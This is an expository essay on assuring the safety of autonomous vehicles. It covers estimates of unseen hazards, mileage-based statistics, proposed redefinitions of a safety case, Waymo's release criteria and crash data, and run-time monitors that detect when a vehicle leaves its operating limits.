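### Estimating what remains unseen

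The statistician I. J. Good published such a method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Good–Turing estimation uses the number of kinds of thing that an observer has seen exactly once, f₁, and the total number of observations, n. The chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly

f₁ ÷ n.

An observation in the record would have been a surprise, given all the others, only if no other observation is of the same kind. The share of such observations is f₁ ÷ n, so a similar share of future observations should be surprises.

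After 10 million miles, the developers in each town have recorded about 1,000 encounters with hazards. In Town A, they have met every hazard many times, so f₁ (the number of hazards met exactly once) is zero, and so is the estimated chance that the next encounter will involve a new hazard. In Town B, they have met about 990 hazards exactly once, so the estimated chance is 990 ÷ 1,000, or 99%. Developers can calculate this estimate without knowing how many hazards exist.

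Software testers already use the method. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied it to a fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of random inputs to other software to look for faults. He tested a widely used library for reading images and counted each different path through its code as a kind. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had followed 447 paths exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was about 0.8 in a million. The fuzzer had caused no crashes, and the estimate gave an upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause one by following a new path.

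Böhme warns that the result covers only inputs that this fuzzer can generate. For a vehicle, the equivalent limit is where and when it was test-driven. A year of unexpected events in Arizona is little help in predicting what will happen in snow, and records from before the scooters arrived cannot be used to predict the scooters.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind of situation. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend Good–Turing estimation to situations that appear too rarely in a dataset, as well as those missing from it. In one test, they sorted recordings from body-worn motion sensors by activity alone, which gave 14 kinds of situation. Adding the tilt of the sensor made 44, and adding the intensity of movement made 78. At each step, more of the expected use fell into situations with too few examples, although the recordings were the same. With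 a still finer division, they estimated that about 95% of use would fall into situations with fewer than five examples.

Fine enough categories would make any dataset look almost empty, so that figure is useful only if the categories follow differences that change how well the system works. A shuttle team would need evidence for treating all cyclists as one category, or for separating those with trailers, umbrellas or large boxes.

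### Counting miles

Developers can avoid having to define kinds by counting deaths or injuries from any cause. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, its true rate is at most about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because the chance that an event with probability p does not happen in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n reaches about 3 ÷ p. By the same rule, the shuttle's 400 detection tests without a miss gave an upper limit of 0.75% on the miss rate.

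In 2016 the research institute RAND applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013 Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died on the roads, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no deadlier, a developer would need to drive them about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million) without a death. Fortune (2016) reported that no developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

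Driverless fleets have since brought the comparison closer to feasible. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025. That is nearly half of RAND's distance, and the total has grown since. Injury rates take far fewer miles to assess because injuries are more common than deaths. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the rule of three requires about 3.9 million miles without an injury.

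The figure of 275 million miles assumes no deaths. Koopman, Kane and Black use the slightly higher death rate of 2016, which gives 255 million miles with no deaths. One death raises the requirement to 403 million miles, and a second to 535 million. They also argue that developers usually should not count miles driven before the last software change that could affect safety. A regularly updated fleet may therefore have driven many miles in total but few on its current software.

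Mileage data covers the heavy tail of rare events, because a death counts whether or not anyone foresaw its cause. But a developer can collect hundreds of millions of driverless miles only by putting a large fleet on the road, so the safety case for deploying that fleet has to rest on other evidence.

### Replies to the heavy-tail argument

In Town B, developers learn about a hazard only by encountering it on the road, and each hazard needs its own fix. Real developers may be able to identify some hazards before encountering them and fix several with one change.

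A trained system can often handle objects it has never seen. A car does not need examples of sofas, ladders and mattresses if it can recognise that something solid is lying in its lane. If this general ability covers 90,000 of Town B's 100,000 hazards, the car would meet a hazard it cannot handle once per 100,000 miles instead of once per 10,000. It would not need to have encountered any of those 90,000 hazards before.

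To support this reply, a developer should remove whole kinds of object or event from the training data and test the system on them. If the system handles 300 such kinds without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the share of kinds it mishandles. In Town B, it could still mishandle up to 1,000 hazards and encounter one of them up to once per million miles. The calculation assumes that the 300 kinds fairly represent the tail, which is hard to ensure because people can withhold only the kinds they have thought of.

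An overall test score is not enough, because common situations dominate it. Pal and colleagues split accuracy into one part for situations the data cover well and another for situations they cover thinly. If 5% of situations are unfamiliar, and a system handles 99.9% of the familiar ones and 90% of the unfamiliar ones, its overall score is 99.4%, even though it fails in one in ten unfamiliar situations.

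There is also evidence that machines do not generalise as people would expect. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its makers had not trained it in rain or near construction work. Recognising each object may not be enough. A car should stop for a pedestrian resting a hand on the fixed pole of a stop sign, wait for them to let go and cross, and then drive on. But if a construction worker is holding up the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign around.

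Cautious driving can protect against many hazards even if none of them has been identified. At 10 km/h the shuttle would have stopped in about 3.3 m, short of the student who stepped out from behind the contractor's van 5 m ahead. A rule to slow down wherever something blocks the view of the roadside would have prevented that collision, whether the obstruction was a van, a hedge or a marquee. Koopman describes slowing for a dog standing oddly in the road, and only then realising that it was straining against a leash too thin to see. The leash ran to a person at the roadside. Without slowing, Koopman might have driven between the dog and the person.

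I find no need to list leashes in such a case, but the driver did have to notice that something was odd.

The evidence for this reply would therefore have to show how often a vehicle slows down in unfamiliar situations rather than driving on at full speed. Koopman warns that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in these situations. A developer also has to count the harm that caution causes, since a vehicle that stops whenever it is unsure can block a fire engine.

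Simulation lets developers test how a system handles rare events without waiting for them to occur. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation* (O'Kelly et al., 2018) uses importance sampling, which simulates dangerous situations more often than they occur and then gives each one less weight in the result. If a cyclist swerves on one trip in 100,000, a developer can simulate the swerve on one trip in ten and count each resulting crash as a ten-thousandth of a crash. In a highway scenario, the method estimated the probability of an accident 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary random simulation.

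Simulation helps most with rare combinations of known elements. The simulator needs a description of normal traffic, and it will not produce scooters unless someone has included them. Koopman, Kane and Black point out that developers still need just as many road miles to discover which rare events matter, although human-driven cars can cover many of those miles. Records from these cars have gaps because people avoid some situations that a machine would drive into. Koopman expects synthetic training data to help with some combinations but doubts that it will be enough.

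A developer who relies on simulation has to show that the simulator matches reality. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm for capturing space debris that appeared to meet its requirements in simulation, until tests on physical hardware revealed gaps.

The developer also needs evidence that the catalogue of simulated scenarios is complete enough. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many recorded scenarios are needed to be 95% sure of having seen every known category and any unknown category that accounts for at least 1 in 1,000 scenarios. By the rule of three, finding the unknown category alone takes about 3,000 recorded scenarios. For simple artificial catalogues, meeting both requirements took about the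 same number.

The researchers needed more scenarios for real traffic. They used machine learning to sort drone recordings of German motorways into categories. They estimated that they needed about 3,900 scenarios with 64 categories but about 30,000 with 128, because a finer division creates rare categories that the recordings must also include. An exact calculation would have taken too much computing. They had trained their model on 9,841 scenarios, which would be enough for 64 categories but too few for 128. They found no reliable way to choose the number of categories. With too few, dissimilar scenarios end up in the same category, and the catalogue can seem complete when a dangerous variant is missing.

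## The proposal to define safety without a fixed operating environment

If developers cannot list every operating condition before release, a safety case that covers only the listed conditions leaves out part of the real operation. In 2024, Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, proposed solving this problem by redefining safety. Under their proposal, a safety case would show that a system meets a set of constraints wherever it operates, instead of showing that it is safe in a given environment.

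### Four duties of a human driver

Koopman and Widen begin with the duties drivers have besides steering and braking. When a developer removes the driver, the machine takes on four of these duties, which existing definitions of safety only partly cover.

One duty is to cope with an open world. For this, ISO 21448 relies on developers finding enough of the hazards before release. UL 4600 accepts that their estimate of safety may still be quite uncertain at release, and requires them to keep measuring and correcting afterwards.

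Another is staying within operational limits, which the standards often leave to a person. Stopping a vehicle safely can be complicated, but Koopman and Widen think it is harder for the vehicle to recognise that it should stop. A car may correctly identify the yellow tape around an accident as a thin strip of plastic that cannot damage it, and drive through it.

Human drivers also adjust to what other people are doing. Someone who sees a large fire a few blocks ahead may take another street to stay out of the fire engines' way. A robotaxi that does not register the smoke as a sign of fire may drive on and block the road without hitting anything. Koopman and Widen doubt that a design team could analyse every such interaction, so they suggest simple rules. For example, a vehicle should clear the lane when a fire engine approaches with its siren on, even if its software detects no risk of a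 collision.

Finally, drivers have to obey the law and ordinary ethical standards. Suppose a study found that rolling slowly through stop signs at empty junctions prevented rear-end collisions and reduced injuries overall. Koopman and Widen expect that people would still object to a car that its maker had programmed to break the law, and a calculation of total harm does not account for that objection.

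### The old and proposed definitions

The proposal is based on safety constraints, which are limits that stakeholders place on risk or on some other aspect of the system. Stakeholders include anyone the system might harm. The old definitions below come from UL 4600 and ISO 26262.

| Term | Existing definition | Proposed definition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | A compelling, comprehensible and valid argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment | A compelling, comprehensible and sound argument, with evidence, that safety engineering has made the system meet a comprehensive set of safety constraints |
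| Safety engineering | None among the core definitions that Koopman and Widen collect from the standards | Methodical work to ensure that the system meets all its constraints throughout its lifecycle, including hazard analysis, validation and feedback from the field |
| Risk | The probability of harm combined with its severity | The probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, combined with how much the consequences matter to stakeholders |
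| Acceptable | Good enough to achieve the overall risk level set in the safety case | Meeting every safety constraint, as the safety case shows |

The most important change is that the definition no longer specifies a fixed operating environment. A developer could still write an operational design domain (ODD) and use it to plan tests, but the safety case would also have to explain what keeps the system inside the ODD and what happens when it leaves. Koopman and Widen allow the developer to assign this responsibility to a human operator where appropriate. Tesla could therefore still have relied on drivers to keep Autopilot off roads with cross traffic, but its safety case would have needed evidence that they did so.

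Changing "valid" to "sound" means that the shuttle's original safety case would have stopped meeting the definition when the contractor parked vans beside the road.

Adding the lifecycle to the definition changes how developers treat surprises. Koopman and Widen write that the car industry in practice presumes a vehicle is safe when it enters production and treats a safety defect found later as a failure of development or manufacturing. Under the new definition, developers would expect surprises after release and deal with them as part of the engineering. Handling the scooters that arrived on campus a year after the shuttle would be routine work for the safety team.

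Under the new definition of risk, a pattern of incidents can matter even if each incident is minor. Koopman and Widen point out that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department took place around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. The district also has an unusually high number of emergency calls, which may explain much of the concentration. The proposed definition would at least require a developer to investigate the pattern.

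ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, has a similar gap. It limits safety to a device's "intended use" instead of an environment. Koopman and Widen argue that a device that works without close supervision has to prevent misuse that a doctor or nurse would otherwise have noticed.

### A cloudburst on the campus loop

Koopman and Widen give the example of sudden torrential rain on a day forecast to be sunny. The shuttle's ODD allows up to 4 mm of rain an hour. Suppose 30 mm an hour starts to fall while the shuttle is halfway round the loop, cutting the distance at which its sensors can detect a person from 20 m to 5 m.

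Under the old definition, the safety case does not cover the shuttle once rain exceeds 4 mm an hour. If the shuttle hits a student in such rain, every statement in the case may still be true. The team may have designed a way for the shuttle to pull over, since ISO 34503 calls for one, but the definition does not require the team to show that the manoeuvre works.

The new definition does. At 20 km/h the shuttle needs 10.5 m to stop. To stop within 5 m, it must travel no faster than about 13 km/h, even if its brakes work as well as before. Slowing from 20 to 13 km/h takes only about a second and a half, including the half-second before the brakes engage. But if the shuttle takes ten seconds to recognise the cloudburst, it travels more than 55 m too fast to stop in time for a student. The team therefore needs evidence about how quickly the shuttle recognises heavy rain.

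The team also needs to show that the shuttle will stop somewhere acceptable, for example where it won't block the fire engine route. After the storm, the team should check whether its assumptions about sudden rain were right. None of this improves the shuttle's sensors, but it would reveal a gap in the team's argument if they had never measured the recognition time.

### Whether anyone can prove an unbounded claim

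A safety claim that covers every environment seems to need evidence from all of them, and Koopman's own heavy-tail argument suggests that nobody can collect that evidence. Careless wording could make matters worse. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds passages in German law that seem to require a complete absence of risk. Taken literally, these passages would forbid the automated vehicles that the law is meant to permit.

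Koopman and Widen allow some risk. Their constraints can include a limit on total risk, and a vehicle can meet that limit in unfamiliar conditions by slowing down or stopping. The shuttle team does not have to predict every cause of poor visibility to show that the shuttle slows whenever its sensors cannot see far enough. Developers can also admit at release that some hazards remain unknown, because they will get feedback from the field.

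This answers only part of the objection. Rain is easy to measure once someone has thought of it, but the shuttle has no equivalent measurement for a hazard nobody has imagined. The proposal shifts the difficulty from listing environmental conditions to showing that the vehicle will notice when something is wrong, but it offers no way to estimate how often the vehicle will fail to. Koopman and Widen treat how best to achieve a safety goal as outside their paper's scope. In practice, developers would probably have to claim, with a stated confidence, that total risk, including the poorly known risk outside the ODD, is below some level.

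### When constraints conflict or cost lives

Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. Suppose a region has 100 road deaths a year, 20 of them pedestrians. With the new technology it would have 50 deaths, 40 of them pedestrians, while deaths among everyone else would fall from 80 to 10. A constraint that no group may become worse off would keep these vehicles off the road, and 50 more people would die each year than with the technology, for as long as it would increase pedestrian deaths.

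The two authors concede that constraints may reduce a system's benefits and possibly even its net safety. They defend constraints at more length in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), where they argue that automated vehicles must be at least as safe as human drivers overall, but that this is not enough. Their legal argument is that courts judge what a driver did on a particular occasion, and someone who has saved a thousand lives does not receive "a coupon for one free homicide". They add that a pattern in the deaths may reveal a fault that the developer could fix at reasonable cost. The choice would then be between releasing the vehicles now and releasing better ones later. The constraint would therefore do less harm, but people would still die during the delay.

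A third argument is that total harm is easy to misestimate. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest, so a comparison that ignores the type of road can be badly misleading. Koopman and Widen also describe a "risk subsidy". For example, automated cars might have 10% fewer deaths than average entirely because of automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The computer driver could still be worse than a person driving the same car, and the total would not show it. I think this risk of error is the best reason to have constraints even if one cares only about total harm, because constraints give some protection when the estimate is wrong.

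Constraints can also contradict each other. One rule might require a car to clear the lane for a fire engine while another forbids it to cross a solid line. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, Koopman recommends meeting every constraint first, including those on net risk, risk transfer and negligent behaviour, and only then optimising for whatever the developer likes. If no design can meet them all, someone has to relax a constraint, and the proposed definitions do not specify who decides or whose requirements take priority.

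### Whether the existing wording is enough

ISO 26262 already defines unreasonable risk by society's moral concepts, and those could easily cover transferring risk to pedestrians. UL 4600 lets the developer define acceptable risk and requires feedback after release. A conscientious developer could therefore do everything Koopman and Widen want without new definitions.

They reply that many companies use a standard mainly to comply with it, and have a strong incentive to choose the cheapest interpretation. They add that a standard's own text should make its meaning clear, without separate guidance. Their argument is plausible, given how Tesla's written limits worked in practice, although the paper does not test whether different wording changes what companies do. The new wording also allows a low-cost interpretation, because a developer could consult few stakeholders and call the resulting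 constraints comprehensive.

Koopman has continued to argue for the definitions. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) asks an audience whether it would rather eat something poisonous, non-toxic or edible. In this analogy, absence of unreasonable risk corresponds to "non-toxic", because it means the vehicle is not dangerous enough for a recall, which is less than people want. Embedded Online Conference's *Embodied AI Safety* describes a talk on Koopman's newer book, which covers robotaxis, medical devices, household robots and other machines that use machine learning in the physical world.

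McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, adopt the proposal's view that developers manage risk by enforcing constraints, and apply it to any complex system, autonomous or not. But no standard appears to have adopted the new definitions. The third edition of UL 4600 (2023) still ties the safety case to a specified environment. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) also describes the task as ensuring safety within defined ODDs.

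### York's alternative: a separate argument for operation outside the limits

The York guidance, which Hawkins and colleagues updated in July 2026, also keeps the old definition of a safety case. But its top claim doesn't specify an environment. The two branches below that claim cover operation both inside and outside the defined context, so the guidance achieves much of what Koopman and Widen want without changing the definition.

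For the outside branch, the developer must show that the system can detect when it is leaving its defined domain, has a strategy for staying sufficiently safe outside it, and can cross the boundary safely in either direction.

Engineers first describe the conditions they expect outside the domain and look for hazards there. A drone that a storm has blown out to sea, for example, should not use its usual landing routine on water. The engineers then decide how the system will recognise the domain's boundary, often through a substitute for the condition that matters. A car may have no instrument that measures rainfall directly, but its automatic wipers switch to high speed in heavy rain. If they switch at a lower intensity than the ODD's limit, the car can use the change as an early warning. The shuttle's limit is 4 mm an hour, so wipers that speed up at 3 mm an hour would leave a margin.

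The engineers have to test whether the system recognises the boundary too early, too late or by mistake. Rainfall that fluctuates around the threshold could make the shuttle stop and start repeatedly, so the guidance suggests treating a system as outside its domain for a minimum time after each crossing.

Each handover of control between an autonomous system and a person can go wrong. The guidance describes a ship that can steer itself only in wide channels. On a route of varying width, it may hand control to its crew and take it back many times. The guidance also reports that drivers who take over from an automated car can need about 35 seconds to steady the steering. A handover is therefore a poor response to a flash flood.

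The engineers then choose a strategy that minimises risk outside the domain, and verify that the system carries it out. An underwater vehicle that has sunk too deep can rise again, but a car in a storm cannot change the weather, so it needs another way to reduce the danger.

For a team with a shuttle to release, these steps are more useful than a new definition. They do not solve the problem of unimagined hazards because, according to the guidance, engineers can analyse only the outside conditions they can imagine. The guidance also leaves out safety work after release and the legal and ethical questions, and assumes that somebody else has produced an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe". Koopman and Widen's proposal is vaguer about method but includes all of these. The guidance notes that engineers usually decide whether a risk is acceptable, while passengers and other road users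 bear it.

### How Waymo decides that a release is safe enough

Waymo bases its approach on the existing definition of safety, the absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo (2023) divides hazards into three groups, which cover the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the running of the service. According to Waymo (2025), the industry still has no consensus on how a company should show that it is ready to deploy.

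*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) describes twelve criteria that Waymo uses to review new releases. Some concern the engineering process, such as cybersecurity and the handling of software bugs. For others, Waymo compares the system's predicted collision rate with a human benchmark and tests how well the system avoids collisions that other road users start. Waymo also tracks how often it discovers new kinds of scenario that could cause serious injury. Like the Good–Turing estimate, this rate gives some idea of what remains unseen.

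Several of Waymo's criteria resemble Koopman and Widen's constraints, including its targets for not obstructing traffic, obeying road rules and behaving well around pedestrians and cyclists. Favarò and colleagues call it a "false choice" to judge a system either by its total harm or by its conduct in individual events, and say a developer needs both.

Under Koopman and Widen's definition, a system that fails any one constraint is unacceptable, whereas Waymo considers its criteria together and gives none of them formal priority. A strong result on collisions might therefore, in principle, outweigh a weak one on obstructing traffic. Waymo's method avoids the deadlock that conflicting constraints could cause, but relies more on its managers' judgement. Favarò and colleagues add that single events have blocked or restricted deployments.

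Waymo also keeps the ODD and uses it to control risk. It can exclude dense fog from a release, send new software to part of the fleet first, or cap the fleet's mileage. It can allow fewer miles in a city with less predictable weather, even though the same written limit on rain applies everywhere. After release, a monitoring team looks for new sources of harm and can have the service partly or completely suspended.

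Waymo also uses its safety case to test whether this whole process is reasonable. To limit confirmation bias, people who did not develop the process write the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks their work. Favarò and colleagues describe the questions Waymo asks about a release but do not publish the numerical targets it must meet. They say that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure.

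### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes results from the road in *Safety Impact*, which covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The approximate counts below are based on its published figures.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
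| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,020 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 440 | 80 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Waymo counts its crashes from the reports that operators must file with the US regulator NHTSA, and includes them regardless of blame. Koopman and Widen ask for this, since a careful driver also avoids crashes that would have been someone else's fault. The figures for human drivers come from police reports and mileage data for the same areas. Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the figure for all injuries because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police.

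The reductions are too large to be due to chance. There were only three serious crashes, but even the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, about 8.8 crashes, would be 85% below the human figure. The reduction in crashes with injuries has also been steady. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles, which found 80% fewer of these crashes. The fleet has since driven 38 times as far, and the reduction is now 82%.

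Newer cars do not seem to explain the difference either. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily-injury claims were 92% below those of the general driving population, and 90% below those of people driving the latest generation of vehicles. If modern safety equipment were the main reason for Waymo's advantage, the second figure should have been much smaller. The reinsurer Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo, so it is not fully independent.

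Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were all far below the human benchmark, unlike in the example where pedestrians become less safe while everyone else becomes safer. The improvement was smallest for rear-end injury crashes, which fell by 48%, compared with 96% for injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. Rear-end collisions now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

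The comparison applies only to the conditions in which Waymo drives. It leaves out freeways, and the cities have little snow. The human benchmark does not account for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point out that the fleet drives only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The main table combines deaths with serious injuries, so it cannot show whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes.

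A more important limit for Koopman and Widen's purposes is that Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its vehicle. The total therefore excludes cases where a robotaxi delays an ambulance, or causes two other cars to collide without being hit itself. The record is strong evidence on one constraint, net risk, and good evidence on the transfer of risk between types of road user, but it contains almost nothing on obstruction or illegal driving.

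Waymo says that these figures do not establish whether its cars are "safe enough", and it leaves that question to the review before each release. Koopman's (2025) post to a mailing list for safety engineers, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, lists changes in the surroundings and software updates as reasons why earlier mileage may no longer apply. The steady results over many millions of miles make a sudden deterioration less likely, but they cannot rule out a faulty update that reaches the whole fleet at once.

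## How a system detects that it has reached its operational limits

York's guidance and Koopman and Widen's definitions both require evidence that a vehicle can recognise when it is leaving its operational design domain (ODD). A run-time monitor does this by checking during operation whether the system is within its limits and working properly. Some limits are easy to monitor because an instrument measures them. Others are not in any specification, so the monitor has to detect signs that the situation is unfamiliar.

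### Limits that an instrument can measure

The European Commission's draft rules for automated shuttles (2021) include a minimum visibility in fog, a maximum rainfall and a maximum depth of water that the vehicle may drive through. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes similar limits for a camera system that finds the runway when an aircraft is landing. The system's operational design domain (ODD) includes a cone of permitted positions and angles. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and must not roll more than 10° to either side. A monitor can check these limits using satellite positioning and motion sensors.

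The alarm threshold should usually be stricter than the limit, because instruments have errors and the vehicle needs time to respond. For the campus shuttle, the team might calculate thresholds like these, with invented figures:

| Limit in the ODD | Allowance | Alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the campus loop | 1 m of position error, plus 10.5 m to stop | 11.5 m before the gate to the public road |
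| Visibility of at least 100 m | Visibility may fall by 20 m while the shuttle drives to a stopping place, and the sensor may read 10% too high | A reading of 132 m |
| Rain up to 4 mm an hour | The gauge may read 0.5 mm too low, and the rain may increase by another 0.5 mm before the gauge responds | A reading of 3 mm an hour |
| A working data link | Messages arrive ten times a second, and single losses are normal | Five missing messages in a row |

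The visibility threshold is (100 + 20) × 1.1, or 132 m. With this wide margin, the shuttle will stop on some mornings when visibility never drops below 110 m. For the data link, the team delays the alarm until contact has been lost for half a second, so that one lost message does not interrupt the service. The shuttle travels 2.8 m in that time.

The monitor also needs rules that cover several readings at once, because conditions can be dangerous in combination. Christensen and colleagues give the example of an aircraft, whose acceptable landing speed depends on weather and visibility.

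### Shrinking the permitted domain during a trip

The vehicle's own condition also affects where it can safely drive. Mud on a sensor may prevent the shuttle from seeing far enough, even when the weather and the road are within the ODD. *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction* (Colwell, Phan and colleagues, 2018) proposes that the vehicle should then reduce its permitted domain while driving, and calls the reduced version a restricted operational domain.

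*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) describes a design in which health monitors check the vehicle's subsystems and send their results to a manager component, which works out the current restrictions. Another monitor checks whether the vehicle is within them. A supervisor then selects an operating mode, such as an emergency manoeuvre.

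Suppose mud cuts the distance at which the shuttle detects people from 20 m to 8 m. A health monitor could notice this if a mapped lamp post that normally appears at 20 m now appears only at 8 m. The team wants the shuttle to stop with 2 m to spare, so its stopping distance can be at most 6 m. At v metres a second, the stopping distance in metres is 0.5v + v² ÷ 4, which equals 6 when v is 4. The manager would therefore lower the speed limit on the loop from 20 km/h to 14.4 km/h. The 10 km/h limit near crossings could stay. If the detection range fell to 3 m, the shuttle could travel at only about 4 km/h, and the team might prefer to take it out of service.

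Colwell's University of Waterloo thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, describes a proof of concept he built for the university's research vehicle. The design did not specify how the driving software should use the monitoring results. *Supporting Safe Decision Making* adds that a vehicle needs a faster layer of protection, because choosing a new manoeuvre can take seconds and some faults require a quicker reaction.

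Later work has taken up the idea. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) compares it with a scheme for remotely driven vehicles. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitors that detect an approaching limit and reduce the vehicle's functions before normal driving becomes unsafe. A UN group on automated lane keeping has also worked on ways to adapt speed when braking or detection range is impaired, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs.

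### Inside the ODD but unfamiliar to the model

A student cycles along the loop towing a child in a trailer. The day is dry and bright, the shuttle's sensors are clean, and the ODD allows bicycles, so every reading is within its threshold. But if the team trained its detector on pictures of ordinary bicycles, the software may not recognise the trailer.

Hodge and colleagues explain such cases with a diagram of nested regions. The outermost region is the world, with everything the system could possibly meet. The ODD is a region within it, and the model has learned only part of the ODD. Even that part has gaps, where training has failed. They use a European car's traffic-sign detector as an example:

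- A Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD.
- A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training data may contain too few pictures of it for the model to learn it.
- The data may include enough pictures of another sign, but the model still fails to learn it because its developers chose training settings that gave the best overall score.

A monitor that checks only the written conditions would miss the last two. Engineers try to find unfamiliar inputs with out-of-distribution detection, which covers methods for recognising inputs unlike those a machine-learning model was trained on. An input may be unfamiliar in appearance, such as a known street at night when all the training pictures show daylight, or in content, such as a new kind of vehicle. Hodge and colleagues point out that a system may need to respond differently to a blurred road sign than to a sign it has never seen.

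An unfamiliar input can be harmless. Hodge and colleagues describe a robot trained to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work as well under black ceilings, but a detector may flag them because they look different from the training data. A model can also make mistakes on inputs that closely resemble its training data. Dario and colleagues therefore treat looking for signs of model error as a separate task, which they call out-of-model-scope monitoring.

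### Three ways to recognise an unfamiliar input

The simplest method uses the model's own confidence. A classifier gives each category i a raw score zᵢ, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) ÷ (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

The monitor raises the alarm if the largest share is below a threshold, such as 0.8. Suppose the shuttle's detector has three categories: pedestrian, cyclist and wheelchair user. A pedestrian scores 4, 1 and 0, which gives a largest share of 0.94. A scooter rider scores 3.5, 1.5 and 0, which gives 0.86, so the monitor wrongly accepts the label "pedestrian". This happens because the shares must add up to 1 across the known categories, and none of them is "something else". The method also fails if the detector misses an object, because there is no score to check.

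Another family of methods measures distance from the training data. Engineers run the training pictures through the network and record the internal values for each one. During operation, the monitor calculates the average distance between the new picture's values and those of the closest recorded pictures. It raises the alarm if this distance is larger than, for example, 99% of the distances for familiar pictures that the engineers held back. The method depends on the internal values differing between familiar and unfamiliar objects, and Hodge and colleagues warn that the two may have similar shapes or textures, as a pedestrian and a scooter rider do.

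Engineers can also test how well a network handles the input, for example with an autoencoder, which compresses a picture into a short code and then rebuilds the picture from it. If engineers train the autoencoder only on familiar pictures, it should rebuild those well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy triggers the alarm. This method works less well for inputs near the edge of the training data.

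A related approach compares several networks trained separately for the same task. Five networks agree if they all put the probability that an object is a pedestrian between 0.90 and 0.95. If their estimates range from 0.2 to 0.9, the training data was probably not enough to determine the answer. Monte Carlo dropout imitates such a group with a single network by switching off random parts of it and repeating the calculation. Hodge and colleagues consider these approximations insufficient for most safety-critical uses during operation, although engineers can use them in testing.

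### Error rates in recent experiments

Any of these monitors can detect every problem if its threshold is low enough, so a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for systems that learn by trial and error, describes a common measure, which is the share of normal inputs that a monitor flags when its threshold is set to detect at least 95% of anomalies. A monitor that can't distinguish anomalies from normal inputs would flag about 95% of the normal ones.

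Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested monitors for a system that detects road users with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. They used 6,019 moments, or frames, from 150 recorded city drives. In 918 of these frames, the system had missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 m long and 11 m wide ahead of the car. Their own monitor is a small network that reads a summary of the detector's internal values over four frames. At a detection rate of 95%, the false-alarm rates were:

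| Monitor | Good frames wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| The detector's highest confidence score | 95.7% |
| Distance from the 50 nearest good frames in the training data | 87.4% |
| Trained monitor, one frame | 81.8% |
| Trained monitor, four frames | 75.9% |

Using the detector's confidence to flag failures did slightly worse than chance overall, probably because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, and so more often include one that the detector is sure about. The best monitor would have raised about 870 true alarms and 3,870 false ones, so only 18% of its alarms would have been real, compared with 15% if frames were picked at random. Catching only half of the failures would reduce the false-alarm rate to 24%, which is still high. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present the monitor as a lightweight supporting signal that cannot assure safety alone.

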